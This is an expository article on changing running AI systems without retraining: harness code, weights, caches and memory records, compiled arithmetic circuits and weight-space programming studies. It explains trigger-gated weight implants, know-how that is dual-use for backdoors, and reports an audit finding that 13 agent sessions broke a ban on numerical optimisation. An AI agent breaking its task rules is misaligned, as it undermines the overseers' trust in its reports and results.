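# Code injection and memory transfer: changing the internals of a running AI system

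## What code injection and memory transfer mean for an AI system

Code injection and memory transfer are two ways to change what an AI system does without retraining it. In code injection, engineers add or replace a procedure that the system runs, either in the software around a trained model or in the model's own numbers. In memory transfer, they put knowledge or experience from elsewhere into a system, in a form it can use. Any such deliberate change to a system's code, weights, working state or stored memory is an edit, and the trained model that receives it is the host model. Both terms are descriptive. No founding paper proposes them as a pair, and no school of research goes by either name.

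"Code injection" also has an older and much better-known meaning in computer security. MITRE's *CWE-94*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a flaw in which a product builds program code partly from outside input and fails to neutralise characters that could change what the code does. In one of the entry's examples, a short Python script asks for a list of numbers to add up and passes the reply to `eval`, a function that executes text as code. If a user types a command to delete files instead, the script deletes them. The entry also lists software frameworks for language models that turned a user's input into Python and ran it. An engineer who edits a system has the owner's permission and an attacker does not, but the mechanism can be much the same, because something that arrives as data ends up running as instructions.

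### A model inside a harness

An AI agent in 2026 consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers now call the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, $y = LM_m(c)$, and a harness as the external execution system around the model. The harness assembles the context, calls the model, runs any tool requested in the output, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding, and divided each into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of other agents, and extensions. The smallest agent has roughly 100 lines of code, partly because it omits coordination. Anthropic's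 glossary describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model.

Suppose a developer types "The test server listens on port" into such an agent for the model to complete. The model answers 8080, a common default, but the server moved to port 9090 this morning. An engineer can make the agent answer 9090 by changing any of four things: the harness code, the model's weights, the activations and attention cache that exist while the model runs, or a record in the agent's external memory.

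### From six tokens to the next one

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example is treated here as six tokens, one per word, though a real tokenizer might split it differently. The model looks up a learned vector for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector of the same length for the token's position, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). The sum starts the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the network reads from and adds to, so the example has six such vectors. In OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b, each vector has 2,880 numbers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

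A network built this way is a transformer, and each of its layers makes two additions to the stream. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a preprint on very small bilingual models, writes them like this for the token at position $t$:

$$u_t = x_t + \mathrm{Mixer}(N(x_t))$$

$$x'_t = u_t + \mathrm{FFN}(N(u_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream before the layer and $x'_t$ is the stream after it. The mixer is usually attention, FFN is the feed-forward network (also called the MLP layer), and $N$ is normalisation.

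Attention carries information from one token to another. The layer multiplies each normalised stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at "port" with the keys of all six tokens, turns the six scores into proportions, and adds up the six values in those proportions. The result goes into the stream at "port", which can then carry the information that the sentence concerns a test server. Several attention heads do this in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b.

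The MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the results and uses a second matrix to return them to the width of the stream. In the common SwiGLU form, one set of intermediate numbers multiplies another, so a unit adds nothing when its multiplier is zero. An engineer can use this multiplier as a gate that is zero unless a trigger is present, so that an added component has no effect on other inputs. The gate is imperfect because the SwiGLU multiplier, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, is exactly zero only at $z=0$. It is about −0.27 at $z=-1$ and about −0.0005 at $z=-10$, so the component still has a small effect on other inputs unless $z$ is zero or far below it.

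Normalisation also matters to anyone who writes into the stream. For a vector $z$ of $m$ numbers, the RMS form, which gpt-oss-120b and the small bilingual models use, is

$$N(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j z_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each position and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor depends on the whole vector. Take four numbers, (1, 1, 1, 1), with every $\gamma$ equal to 1. They pass through unchanged. If an edit writes 7 into the last position, the divisor becomes the square root of 13, and the other three numbers come out at 0.28. The edit never touched them, yet the next component receives them at about a quarter of their former strength.

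After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at "port" once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. "8080" scores highest, and the software appends it and repeats the process for the next token. The software keeps the keys and values of the six earlier tokens in the attention cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. gpt-oss-120b has 8 key-value heads per layer, each with a key and a value of 64 numbers, so the cache holds 1,024 numbers per token in every layer, or 6,144 per layer for the six tokens.

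The matrices in this account are weights, which are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. The streams, queries, keys and values are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to a host model or remove from it. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 numbers, about 2 per cent of the original's 589,824.

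### Four places to make an edit

| Place | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | One way to get "9090" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The agent's developers; users, through settings and extensions | Until someone ships another version or removes the extension | Add a tool that looks the port up in the server's configuration |
| Weights and adapters | Whoever holds the weight files; customers of a hosted model usually cannot | Until someone overwrites the weights or detaches the adapter | Alter an MLP matrix so that "9090" outscores "8080" |
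| Activations and attention cache | Whoever controls the software that runs the model | One computation for activations; a session for the cache, or longer if someone saves it | Add a vector to the stream at "port" |
| Memory records | Users, developers and often the model itself | Until someone revises or deletes the record | Save the line "test server: port 9090" |

Authors differ on what the harness includes. Barbaste and colleagues make memory one of its seven parts, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes persistent memory and reusable skills. This grouping is reasonable for describing the software, but memory and the program are better treated separately when editing it, because a user can add a memory record by typing a sentence, while changing the program usually takes a developer and a release.

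A memory record is a readable entry such as a fact, a past episode or a piece of advice. Claude Code has two main kinds: the CLAUDE.md file, which users write, and notes that the model writes from the corrections and preferences it receives, which Anthropic calls auto memory. Neither has any effect until the harness puts it into the context window, the limited span of text the model can take in at once. At the start of each session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index to the model's notes, so a record can stay on disk for months without reaching the model. A remark in conversation is even easier to lose. When the context window fills up, the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk but replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit a remark such as "the port is 9090 now".

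If the new port were stored in the weights, it would be available on every call without retrieval, but nobody could find it by reading the file. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates external records strongest for tracing, permissions and deletion, and memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion. Adapters fall somewhere between. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory that engineers absorb into a model's original parameters from memory that they attach in additional ones, and only the attached kind leaves the original weights intact. *Learning to Remember* adds that an ordinary LoRA stays fixed after training, so it is not a working memory system until someone specifies how to write to it, combine it with others, call it up and roll it back.

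The attention cache is the hardest of the four to classify, because how long it lasts depends on what the operator does with it. *KEEP* (2026), a preprint on planning for embodied agents, describes a system that stores memories as key-value pairs in a computer's main memory and loads the relevant ones onto the graphics processor when a task needs them. The storage grows with every token. A commercial service may instead drop a prompt from its cache after a period of inactivity, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) mentions. If the cache came from text, dropping it only causes a delay, since the model can process the text again. But if an engineer has altered the cached numbers directly, reprocessing the text won't restore the edit, which is lost unless there is a separate copy.

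Two more terms apply in all four places. Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. If the new weights also produce "9090" for the production server, which never moved, the edit has poor locality. A snapshot is a saved copy of code, weights and state that engineers can use to restore the system.

The line between injecting code and transferring memory is less firm than the two names suggest. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) defines a program as a structure of actions that a system can execute and data as the parts it cannot, and notes that a program at one level of description can be data at another. For example, the harness loads the memory record "check the configuration file before naming a port" as a string of characters, but the record works as a procedure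 once the model follows it. Even the weights are data to the program that multiplies them. Saying where an edit goes and what form it takes is therefore more informative than arguing over which name it deserves.

### Copying an educated memory

Proposals to load one machine's experience into another are older than language-model agents. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, made one for NARS, his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which reasons with uncertain beliefs and limited resources. His *A General Theory of Intelligence* lists what shapes such a system over its life. Programmers write an intrinsic core, which never changes afterwards, and give the system executable operations, meaning its sensors, motors and software tools. The system starts with an initial memory, which may be empty. It then goes through a period of education, in which a tutor controls its experience,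 followed by a period of exploration without that control.

Wang says that once one system has been properly educated, engineers can copy its memory into another as the initial memory, so the second system doesn't need its own education. But in the same chapter he says that loading a large number of tasks and beliefs is not the right way to educate such a system.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different things to load. Wang's reason is that a NARS memory holds more than the tasks and beliefs that the system's experience can directly express. During education, the system works on the material and reorganises its goals, beliefs and actions. A copy of the whole memory includes the results of that work, while a list of beliefs contains only the material, which the recipient still has to work through. In the port example, the list would contain the sentence about port 9090.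 A system that had spent a month with the server might also have settled, without being told, how far to trust that sentence over an older one and which goals should lead it to recall the sentence.

Copying memory between NARS systems makes sense partly because every implementation shares the same core design, apart from some parameters. Their operations can differ, so a copied procedure that calls for a robot arm would presumably be useless to a system without one. Thórisson and colleagues note that a program in NARS is itself a statement that can be read as a procedure. Copying the memory therefore copies skills along with facts, which makes memory transfer a form of code injection. Language-model agents can also share their stored records, but they do so as text and between models that may have little in common.

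Wang does not expect a loaded memory to determine a system's behaviour permanently, because later experience can revise it. He would load certain goals and beliefs at the start, in the spirit of Asimov's laws of robotics, but he also holds that goals a system derives for itself can come to conflict with the original ones. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue similarly in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that behaviour depends on both design and experience. They write that hand-coding all the knowledge that even a child-like intelligence needs "borders on the impossible". Language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge from text without hand-coding, so the remark is now somewhat weaker as a forecast about building AI, but it still applies to an engineer who wants to add expertise entry by entry. These arguments are all based on system design, and Wang reports no trial in which a system with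 a copied memory did as well as one that had been educated.

### Explanation as initial values

Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, in *Raising AI* (2014), put the loading problem in a form simple enough to calculate. They survey nine ways of tutoring a machine, among them easier practice tasks, demonstration, coaching and explanation, and illustrate most of them with a Q-learner. This is a program that keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each action in each situation, and mostly picks the action with the highest number. After a step from situation $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with reward $r$, it applies the standard update

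$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ here is a discount on future reward.

An explanation gives the learner knowledge before it starts to practise, so the paper suggests that one could model it by setting the initial Q-values. The paper's learner starts with Q-values of zero, a learning rate of 0.05 and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. The first time it makes the final move correctly, the Q-value for that move rises from 0 to 5, and it needs 59 such successes to pass 95. A tutor could instead write 100 into the table in one step. If the lesson is an analogy, the tutor could fill the new table with values from an old one for a related task.

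The paper does not test this version. It argues that starting a learner with nearly correct values would show nothing interesting and would skip the real difficulty, which is mapping an explanation onto knowledge that the system can use. Someone has to work out which cells of the table the sentence "do not move towards a nearby enemy" refers to, and what numbers to put there. Values borrowed from another task can also be on the wrong scale. The paper reports this problem in learners that practise parts of a task separately, where the values already learned become invalid if the reward for finishing one part differs greatly from what the next part turns out to be worth.

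The mapping problem also arises in a language-model agent, and where the engineer makes the change largely determines whether the engineer or the model has to solve it. The engineer can write "test server: port 9090" in a memory record, which the model then interprets each time. To edit the weights instead, the engineer has to work out which numbers correspond to that sentence and what to change them to. The record is far easier to write, but the model may misread or ignore it. An edit to the weights doesn't depend on the model reading a record, but any error in the mapping becomes part of the model.

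### Kinds of modification, and what a late one does to earlier tests

In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues classify external changes to an AI system by what they alter. A parametric modification changes parameters or weights. An algorithmic modification changes the program, for instance by adding a new function or fixing a bug, and the system's designers can restrict it, for example by allowing only the deletion of rules. A resource modification changes the resources available to the system, such as computing power, but not its parameters or program. They consider parametric modification simple and bounded when the parameters have a clear relation to behaviour, as in an intelligent thermostat. A language model's weights have no such clear relation to its behaviour, so editing them is a parametric modification but is not simple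 or bounded in the same sense.

The scheme fits the four places only roughly. Edits to weights are parametric and edits to harness code are algorithmic, but memory records and caches have no category of their own. The survey does note that ordinary inputs can affect a system's state even when nobody outside can alter its core code. It also grades systems by how far they modify themselves. Systems in the lowest grade start afresh with every input, those in the middle use a fixed algorithm to update learned knowledge, and those in the highest can rewrite any part of their code. An agent with frozen weights that writes its own notes resembles the middle grade. According to the survey, few working systems can rewrite themselves completely, because such systems become very unstable.

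Developers commonly let a system change a good deal in training, then restrict changes during validation and use. Any kind of edit to a well-validated system just before deployment may void all of that validation, because the tests examined an earlier version of the system.

Anthropic experienced something close to this with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, after making three changes that left the model's weights alone. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, in effect a resource modification. In its own tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn,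 so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its choices. The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the harness sends ahead of every conversation, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer.

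Anthropic had tested the system with that last edit, one short passage of text, for several weeks internally and found no regression. This testing was in line with the survey's warning, but it was too narrow to catch the fault. Engineers found the fault only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

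## Writing program logic into a model's weights

For most of what a language model does, nobody knows which weights an engineer would have to change. But a few procedures, such as adding two numbers, are so simple that an engineer can calculate the weights with arithmetic.

### One column of an addition

Take one column of a sum and let $s$ be its two digits plus any carry from the column on its right, which makes a whole number from 0 to 19. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units find the carry:

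$$\text{carry} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-9) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-10)$$

$$\text{digit} = s - 10 \times \text{carry}$$

In an MLP layer, computing the carry takes two neurons that read the sum $s$ from the residual stream, with biases of −9 and −10 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. For 7 + 8, $s$ is 15 and the neurons output 6 and 5, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5. For 4 + 5, both neurons output 0, so there is no carry and the digit is 9.

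On their own, the two neurons would also respond when a recipe or poem produced a number above 9 in the same position of the stream. The engineer therefore multiplies their output by a gate $g$, which is 1 if the model is asked for a sum and 0 otherwise.

Normalisation breaks this circuit. Suppose other numbers in the stream are large and normalisation halves everything entering the layer. The 15 arrives as 7.5, which is below the thresholds of 9 and 10, because those are set in the biases and do not shrink with $s$. Both neurons therefore output zero and the carry is lost.

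One remedy is to keep a 1 in the stream beside $s$ and build the thresholds from it. After halving, this reference is 0.5, the thresholds are 4.5 and 5, and the neurons give 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Next to a reference of 0.5, that still reads as a carry of 1. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, use the same idea in a theoretical setting and represent a value $v$ as

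$$\phi(v) = \frac{(v,\,1,\,-v,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2v^2+2}}$$

For 15, the first two numbers are about 0.706 and 0.047. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so their ratio stays 15. Idealised transformers that work through intermediate steps before answering can provably run any ordinary textbook algorithm, with an overhead per step that grows only polylogarithmically. The proof does not cover how hard it is in practice to fit such a program into a model that already uses its numbers for something else.

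### From toy transformers to pretrained models

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, describes computations as operations that transformer layers can perform. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns each RASP program into the weights of a new transformer. Researchers can test interpretability methods on this transformer because they already know its mechanism, but it can run only that program.

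*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) explains why engineers cannot paste weights compiled by Tracr directly into a current language model. Tracr relies on biases in the MLP layers and on absolute token positions, and it assumes that nothing rescales the residual stream. Many current models have no such biases, encode relative positions and normalise before every layer. Two earlier projects used training to get round these differences. Weng and colleagues (2024) compiled rules into separate modules and trained adapters to connect them to a language model, and Vergara Browne and Soto (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate a compiled program.

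On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which a language model did the compiling itself. Weight-space programming is their name for having a language model read and write another network's weights much as it would read and write code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a small network that plays a version of Breakout, in a single reply and without running anything. They also had a model edit the weights of a pretrained language model, but that edit removed a fault that was hiding an existing skill. It remained largely open whether anyone could write a missing ability into a pretrained model, and several researchers had results on this within three weeks.

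### An agent that adds heads and neurons

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled of these tests. The paper is a preprint by one author, who has not yet released the code or test sets. The agent was Claude Code, and the main host models were two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-1B-it.

The agent adds attention heads and MLP neurons to the host's existing layers, with a gate on almost every group. These gates are products of ReLU or step functions, so they can be exactly zero, unlike the SiLU multiplier in an ordinary SwiGLU layer. In 54 of 55 official sessions, the agent left every original weight unchanged. It could read and analyse weights freely, but it could run the model only 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time. It was not allowed to backpropagate through the network or fit weights to example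 answers.

For each task, the agent had practice problems and a manual based on earlier sessions. It could also use a pass to learn its accuracy on a hidden validation set, without seeing the problems in it. For multiplication and two of the four kinds of reasoning puzzle, the manual contained the algorithm and the token positions that could serve as triggers, so those sessions tested whether a fresh agent could reliably turn a documented design into weights. For the other two kinds of puzzle, the manual gave only what the module had to compute, and the agent designed the circuit.

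The study began with addition. A model writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, so it has to know about carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. One implant, with 330 neurons and 90 heads in six layers, does this as follows:

1. A head checks that the word "Reply" stands at the expected distance before the answer, which opens the gates.
2. Further heads measure the length of the operands and fetch the two digits of the current column.
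3. Two layers work out the carry from a window of columns to the right. A column creates a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, and passes one along if they sum to exactly 9.
4. The last layer adds the digits and the carry, and raises the score of the resulting digit.

All ten official sessions on addition, five in Qwen2.5-1.5B and five in Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced implants that made no mistakes on the sealed test, which included sums of up to 30 digits. The agent could only test sums of up to 12 digits while building them. In the larger model, a LoRA trained on 25,600 practice examples, the most that 50 passes could run, scored 91.5 per cent on sums of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0 per cent on 13 to 20 digits and zero on longer sums.

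The implants are inexact on some inputs because a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can be too long for their finite window. In 5555555555 + 4444444445, for example, a carry from the last column has to pass through nine others. Random operands rarely contain such a run.

The main result is on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Agents wrote modules for six of its 24 subtasks. Three are versions of a puzzle in which people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. The other three involve chains of people who lie or tell the truth, walks that may or may not end where they began, and Boolean expressions. The author then combined the modules in one model. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 19.95 to 41.05, higher than the 7-billion-weight model in the same family, whose best score in three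 measurements was 35.01. Gemma rose from 10.25 to 32.86.

The modules improved Qwen on only six of the 24 subtasks, which limits what the comparison with the larger model shows. Perfect answers on those six would have added 21.37 points to Qwen's score, and the measured gain was 21.10. In at least one case, the modules gave Qwen a new ability. With three objects to track, unmodified Qwen scored 38.0 per cent even when the prompt explained the algorithm, against 33.3 per cent for guessing, while the modules averaged 99.1 per cent on fresh puzzles. On the puzzles about liars, Qwen already scored 83.6 per cent when it reasoned step by step but only 52.0 per cent in a single pass, and the modules made the single pass exact.

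Multiplication was the clearest case of extrapolation. The agent never ran the model on factors of more than 6 digits, but in all ten sessions it wrote modules that were exact on the sealed test up to 20 digits. The LoRA with the same budget scored 1.3 per cent in Qwen and 2.1 per cent in Gemma on the lengths the unmodified model couldn't manage. The comparison was fair for the budget, but the author notes that better training methods for longer inputs exist. On most BBH puzzles in their original wording, the LoRA was about as good as the modules.

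### The sealed test and its exceptions

Before the first session of each stage, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the practice, validation and test sets, the hypotheses, the rules for deciding them, and the wording for reporting most outcomes. The author recorded hashes of these files in git, a version-control system, and timestamped the lists of hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain so that anyone can check that nobody altered the files afterward. An evaluation program with frozen code ran the final test once, on machines where no agent was working. For the BBH and multiplication stage, the author also rebuilt each of the 45 finished modules on a different machine and got identical files.

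The author made about thirty dated amendments, and some test accuracies became visible by accident on three occasions. After the first accident, the author wrote the rule for choosing which modules to combine, and the rule picked the tracking module whose score had appeared. Four candidates were tied at 100 per cent on validation, so the choice probably made little difference to the headline score. An audit by a separate agent also found that 13 of 55 sessions had broken the ban on numerical optimisation by using gradient ascent to set some design constants, though none had used the answers to task examples.

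The author found no change in the combined models' behavior outside their tasks. The KL divergence between the edited and unedited models, which measures how far their predicted probabilities differ, was exactly zero over 1,023,000 token positions of Wikipedia text. The two also gave the same responses on 15,845 items from five other tests. Both ran at 32-bit precision. By comparison, switching the released Qwen model from 16 to 32 bits changed its top prediction at about 237 of every 10,000 positions.

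Four of the 45 single modules failed the side-effect test. One Gemma module for walks changed the top prediction at 44 of every 10,000 positions, and a multiplication module lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points. None of the four went into a combined model, which is part of the reason the combined models passed. A fifth module altered an original weight matrix, and the author could not measure all its side effects. In Gemma, no multiplication module could be combined with the tracking modules without one of them losing answers or changing its predictions.

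Another five of the 50 planned sessions on BBH and multiplication hit a 12-hour limit after only 10 to 19 of their passes, without producing a module.

The gates respond to a particular prompt format. Those in the BBH modules open on the system message and worked examples that the evaluation prompt repeats for every question. An early tracking module made no errors on variants with different names and objects, but it scored 31 per cent on three-object puzzles with restructured sentences, below the unmodified model's 36.7 per cent. The author then warned later agents that sentence construction would vary, and 29 of 35 examined BBH sessions still scored 100 per cent on reworded puzzles. The combined Gemma model, however, scored only 78.3 per cent on reworded walks. The LoRA was usually more sensitive to rewording, and its score in Qwen fell to 55.8 per cent on reworded puzzles about liars.

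The results also depended on hardware. All five Qwen multiplication modules answered one example correctly on an Nvidia L4, but three of them failed on the same example on an Apple laptop, where the model returned its old wrong answer.

### A calculator compiled by formula

Sah derived the weights from formulas and wrote a compiler that produces them, whereas Rivadeneira Quintero used an agent. In this preprint, which also has a single author, Sah gives IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B a calculator for signed numbers of up to six digits. It can add, subtract and multiply, with products of up to seven digits. Sah identifies four obstacles to doing this in a pretrained model.

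The main one is normalisation, which can rescale the circuit's numbers by factors that vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. The layers of these hosts have no biases, so there is nowhere to write a fixed threshold. Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can act as a switch at every scale, because its output shrinks at least with the square of its input. The remedy is to use many copies of a gate, each about 1.7 times as sensitive as the last. Whatever factor normalisation applies, some copies are in their working range, and a change of scale only shifts which ones. The sum approximates an exact identity, for a payload $v$ and a positive reference $r$:

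$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{SiLU}(-e^u r)\,(-e^u v)\,du = \frac{v}{r}$$

If normalisation halves both $v$ and $r$, the right-hand side stays the same. This is the ratio trick from the single column in a form that a SwiGLU layer can compute. With one copy of the gate instead of many, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7 to 8.3 per cent in Granite and from 99.7 to 20.0 per cent in Qwen.

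A circuit must also move digits between tokens. Attention in Granite finds tokens by their relative distance. With positive weights, the wrong distances score at least 61 per cent as high as the right one. Sah uses some negative weights, which make the score negative at every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens. A token with no digit to fetch then attends to itself and reads a zero. Most of Qwen's layers have no ordinary attention, so its circuit uses their short-range memory.

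The residual stream also has no spare room, because a pretrained model uses every direction in it to some extent. When Sah cleared space inside Granite's 2,560 positions, the circuit could still calculate, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. The working version adds 1,140 new positions for the circuit and leaves the old ones unchanged. Normalisation now averages over 3,700 numbers instead of 2,560, so the compiler multiplies the old normalisation weights by $\sqrt{2560/3700}$, about 0.83, to keep the host model's numbers the same.

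The last obstacle occurs only in models such as Qwen 3.5 that use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them. Marking the digit tokens as input for the circuit would also make the model slightly more or less likely to write them. The compiler therefore marks each digit in two positions and gives the two marks opposite signs at the output, so that they cancel.

On 1,200 unseen problems, the first whole number Granite gave was correct 97.1 per cent of the time, up from 15.7 per cent, and Qwen's was correct 99.5 per cent of the time, up from 47.3 per cent. Sah also reports no false activations in 11,134 texts outside the circuits' scope. A LoRA trained on 12,800 examples reached only 42.2 per cent on Granite and 61.7 per cent on Qwen, but it is a weak baseline, because unmodified Qwen scored 73.7 per cent on the problems used for this comparison.

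The circuit depends on numerical precision because it must keep its error below 0.5 to get a carry right. For column values up to 81, Sah proves a worst-case error below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, but the bound is 1.43 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the high scores observed in bfloat16, and Granite's circuit occasionally makes carry errors in that format. Running the circuit in 32 bits beside a 16-bit model removes these errors. The circuit stops working if its own weights are compressed to 8 or 4 bits.

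Even when the circuit calculates correctly, Granite can still give a wrong answer. Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits. An early version of the circuit wrote single digits, and the model's score on a sample of 60 school word problems dropped from 68.3 to 36.7 per cent. In 18 of the 19 problems that it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite misread or mishandled digits in an unfamiliar format. The final version writes the usual chunks, but Granite sometimes adds a decimal point and another digit after the circuit has finished a correct whole number.

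The circuit has only 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite, but storing the wider matrices in full raises memory use from 6.8 to 13.6 GiB. A special runtime that skips the zeros reduces this to 7.9 GiB.

### Beyond arithmetic

Addition suits this approach because people have known the algorithm for centuries. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a much less tidy program, a trained network that writes children's stories one character at a time. They constrained its training so that every hidden neuron makes a yes-or-no decision on a whole number, then compiled each decision as the difference of two ReLUs, as in the carry formula. Bfloat16 cannot represent every whole number above 256 exactly, so they also limited the number of inputs to each neuron.

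The generator occupies 40 new layers in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B and produces one character per pass. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a whole processor into a Qwen model and ran a story generator on it as ordinary software, which took about 25,000 passes per character. But the constraints made the newer generator worse at predicting text, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894. The finished file is 18.1 GB, although Qwen3.5-0.8B's own weights would take about 1.5 GB in a 16-bit format.

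In the preprint *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks on small networks that are not chat models. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program $p$ that takes a network's weights $W$ and some task knowledge $I$, such as a rule or a few examples, and returns new weights, $W' = p(W, I)$. One network translated simple commands into actions, but it had seen the word "jump" only on its own and got every longer command containing it wrong. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run" and added an output for the new action. These edits changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the longer commands to 99.8 per cent. In a navigation network, an edit based on eight demonstrations raised success at picking up objects from 0 to 98.4 per cent.

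These edits are small because they connect a new item to something the network could already do, so they differ in kind from an implant that multiplies numbers. They also show why it is worth keeping the program that makes an edit as well as the changed weights. Ten programs written for one image classifier kept, on average, 83 to 110 per cent of their benefit when the team reran them on five separately trained networks. Copying the changed weights directly gave almost no benefit, because each network arranges its weights differently.

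Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) independently checked the Breakout result over three days at the Alan Turing Institute and published a working note, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT post. They averaged 515 on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else, so Astra was not copying a network from its training data. The original comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the trained network scored only 25 after 500 million steps, while other researchers have reported 679 with better-tuned training.

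Goworek and colleagues also found that only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT network Astra wrote are non-zero, and that most of its units act as on-off switches. Two models translated the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The recovered program predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

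The team asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody can state clean rules. Astra's attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0 per cent, and ordinary training gets 96.7 per cent.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three frontier models to write the weights of networks that answer four-option school science questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, averaging 36.1 per cent with small two-layer Transformers and 43.1 per cent with larger published architectures; guessing would give 25 per cent. When the models could choose their own design, all three built a table with one fact per row and a fixed procedure for looking facts up. The best table reached 54.4 per cent. Removing a row changed about one of 3,530 answers, so errors were easy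 to find and fix. A small pretrained model reached 82.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, so training still works much better than writing weights by hand for broad, loosely structured knowledge.

### The case for an ordinary calculator

One objection is that ordinary software already does these jobs. A harness can pass a sum to a few lines of Python and put the answer back into the text without changing the weights. In the studies that allow a comparison, the ordinary program does at least as well.

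| Task | Written into weights | Program outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit arithmetic with Granite 4.2 3B (Sah) | 97.1 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Object tracking and liar puzzles (Rivadeneira Quintero) | 99 to 100 per cent in the original wording | 100 per cent, in a blog post by Justin Donaldson on a different small model |
| Breakout, both written by Claude Opus 5 (Goworek and colleagues) | Score of about 31 | Score of 580 |

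Sah replies that some operators cannot let a model pause and run outside code, for example on isolated or heavily regulated systems, where every such call gives an attacker another way in. A circuit in the weights avoids this because it runs as part of the model's normal computation. Only some versions have this advantage. Sah's fully stored version needs no extra code but takes twice the memory, and the compact one needs its own runtime. Rivadeneira Quintero's modules load through a custom model file that the operator has to trust and execute, and anyone who can install that file could probably install an ordinary calculator program instead.

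Chawla and Dhiman argue that a specialist inside the host model travels with it and needs no separate service. They concede that a separate specialist can also run locally, and they did not compare the costs of the two approaches. Their system still needs an ordinary program outside the weights to decide when a user wants a story.

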